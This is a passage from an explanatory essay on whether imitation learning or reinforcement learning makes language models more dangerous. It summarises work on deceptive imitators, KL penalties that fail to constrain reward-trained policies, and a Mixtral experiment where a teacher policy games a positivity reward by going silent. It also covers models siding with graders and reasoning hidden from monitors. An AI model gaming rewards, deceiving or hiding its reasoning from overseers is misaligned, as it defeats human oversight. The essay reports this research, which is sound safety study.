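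The second reply is that training should gradually repurpose a part that any deceptive model needs. Such a model must have one part that predicts what a person would write and another that determines whether to output that prediction. During training, the second part always gives a "yes", so a fixed "yes" would do the same job and the part could be used for something more useful. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument is not decisive, since it depends on how the network is built and the two parts might overlap. They also note that Hubinger and colleagues argued only that deception might happen, and drew their examples from reinforcement learning.

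### Good on average, wrong in rare cases

An imitator could also fail without planning anything. Suppose that in each reply it has a one-in-a-million chance of writing something disastrous that no person would write. This raises its average log loss by only 0.000001 nats per reply, far too little to notice in ordinary testing. In a billion replies, it would write about a thousand of these. Errors can also compound. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that a single mistake can lead to completely different events.

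Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's remedy is an imitator that asks for help. It keeps several plausible accounts of how the person behaves and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. Suppose that under one account the person will certainly phone, and under another there is a 70 per cent chance of phoning and a 30 per cent chance of emailing. The imitator phones 70 per cent of the time, never emails, and asks the person what to do the remaining 30 per cent of the time. They prove a limit on how likely an event can become under this imitator if it would have been unlikely with the person in charge. Requests for help quickly become less frequent.

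### Keeping a reward maximiser close to an imitator

Developers train current models first by imitation and then with rewards, so Cohen and Hutter's argument applies directly only to the first stage. Adding a KL penalty in the second stage, to keep the policy close to the imitator, can fail to extend the argument to that stage. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

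A policy can be close to a good imitator and still be far from the person being imitated. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but the imitator gives it a 1 per cent chance. The imitator's average log loss is only 0.01 nats above the minimum. A policy that takes the action 10 per cent of the time has a KL divergence of 0.14 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person.

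The other reason is that an imitator can't know what people would do in a situation unlike any in its data, so it has to assign some probability to many different actions. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. For each program that fits the data, there is another that behaves identically until some new event, such as the first email from a head of state, and then does whatever earns the most reward. Because the event has never happened, both fit the data equally well.

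If the twin is k bits longer, it gets at least 2^(−k) times the weight of the original. A policy that behaves like the twin after the event therefore satisfies

KL(policy ‖ imitator) ≤ k · log 2

for the rest of its existence, however long that is. With k = 20, the imitator gives the twins' behaviour a weight of at least about one in a million, and the divergence is at most 14 nats. The value of k depends on how simple the reward and the event are to describe. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

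Strong optimisation can make such an unlikely behaviour nearly certain. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the exact solution of RLHF as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. With λ = 0.1, a reward advantage of two points raises a one-in-a-million chance to 99.8 per cent. This can happen even when the reward errors are not heavy-tailed.

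Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with an open language model, Mixtral. They trained a policy to play a teacher, while the original model played the student. The reward was a program's estimate of how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for an empty reply. They limited the total KL divergence over the conversation instead of penalizing it.

With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, even after the student said things like "I didn't want to bother you." The student went silent too, and each empty reply earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after a few empty turns the original model was also more likely to produce them. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. A language model acting as judge still preferred the original teacher over the 10-nat version in 84.7 per cent of comparisons,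 and over the 20-nat version in 88.7 per cent.

A policy with a 10-nat limit can always do something that the original model does in only one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly stay silent even that often, so the policy had probably moved further from people than from the model that imitates them. The experiment produced bad teaching rather than a catastrophe. It also did not test their claim that strategies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple to describe, and no computer can run the ideal imitator exactly.

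Cohen and colleagues suggest using the imitator that asks for help as the starting model. This imitator probably never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so a policy close to it is at least as close to the person. How to approximate such an imitator with a language model is still an open question. The safeguard could also rule out useful behaviour. In a forum discussion of the paper, one reader noted that people might welcome a cure for malaria even if finding it took steps that no person would have taken.

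### Less reinforcement learning at the same level of ability

If the penalty is unreliable, developers could use less reinforcement learning. The forum post *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues for this because training a model only to imitate human writing gives it little incentive to surpass people or plan ahead, while rewards for solving hard problems encourage both. The post accepts RLHF as long as it doesn't make a model much more capable. On this view, a checker can be more dangerous than a reward model, despite being harder to fool, because it can reward strategies no person would think of.

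The main objection to this comparison is that one model is more capable than the other. To be equally useful with less reinforcement learning, a model would probably have to be larger and do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. A smaller model that has learned through rewards to write out its reasoning might be easier to monitor. But rewarding the final answer can make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to how the model reached that answer.

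The type of reward matters too. Rewarding each step of a task leaves a model little freedom, while rewarding only the final result lets it get there any way it can. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. With the same amount of computing, this model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests than one trained on the usual data, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The experiment shows that developers can make reinforcement learning safer without doing less of it, but it included no model trained only by imitation.

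Evidence is mixed on whether more reinforcement learning makes models side with their graders more. Højmark and colleagues expect models to do so increasingly, as o3 did, because every leading developer is scaling up reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after training with verifiable rewards, but did not reproduce the o3 result.

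### What each side would have to show

Defenders of imitation would have to show that an imitator still behaves like a person in situations its examples don't cover, above all when it has more power than any person has had. They would also have to show either that an imitator can be useful enough without much reinforcement learning, or that some penalty reliably keeps a reward-trained policy close to human behavior.

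Critics who think imitation itself is dangerous would need to find a hidden goal, or planning without human limits, in a model trained only by imitation. Those who think reinforcement learning adds no special danger would need to compare equally capable models trained in different ways. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, which could help explain any difference between those models.
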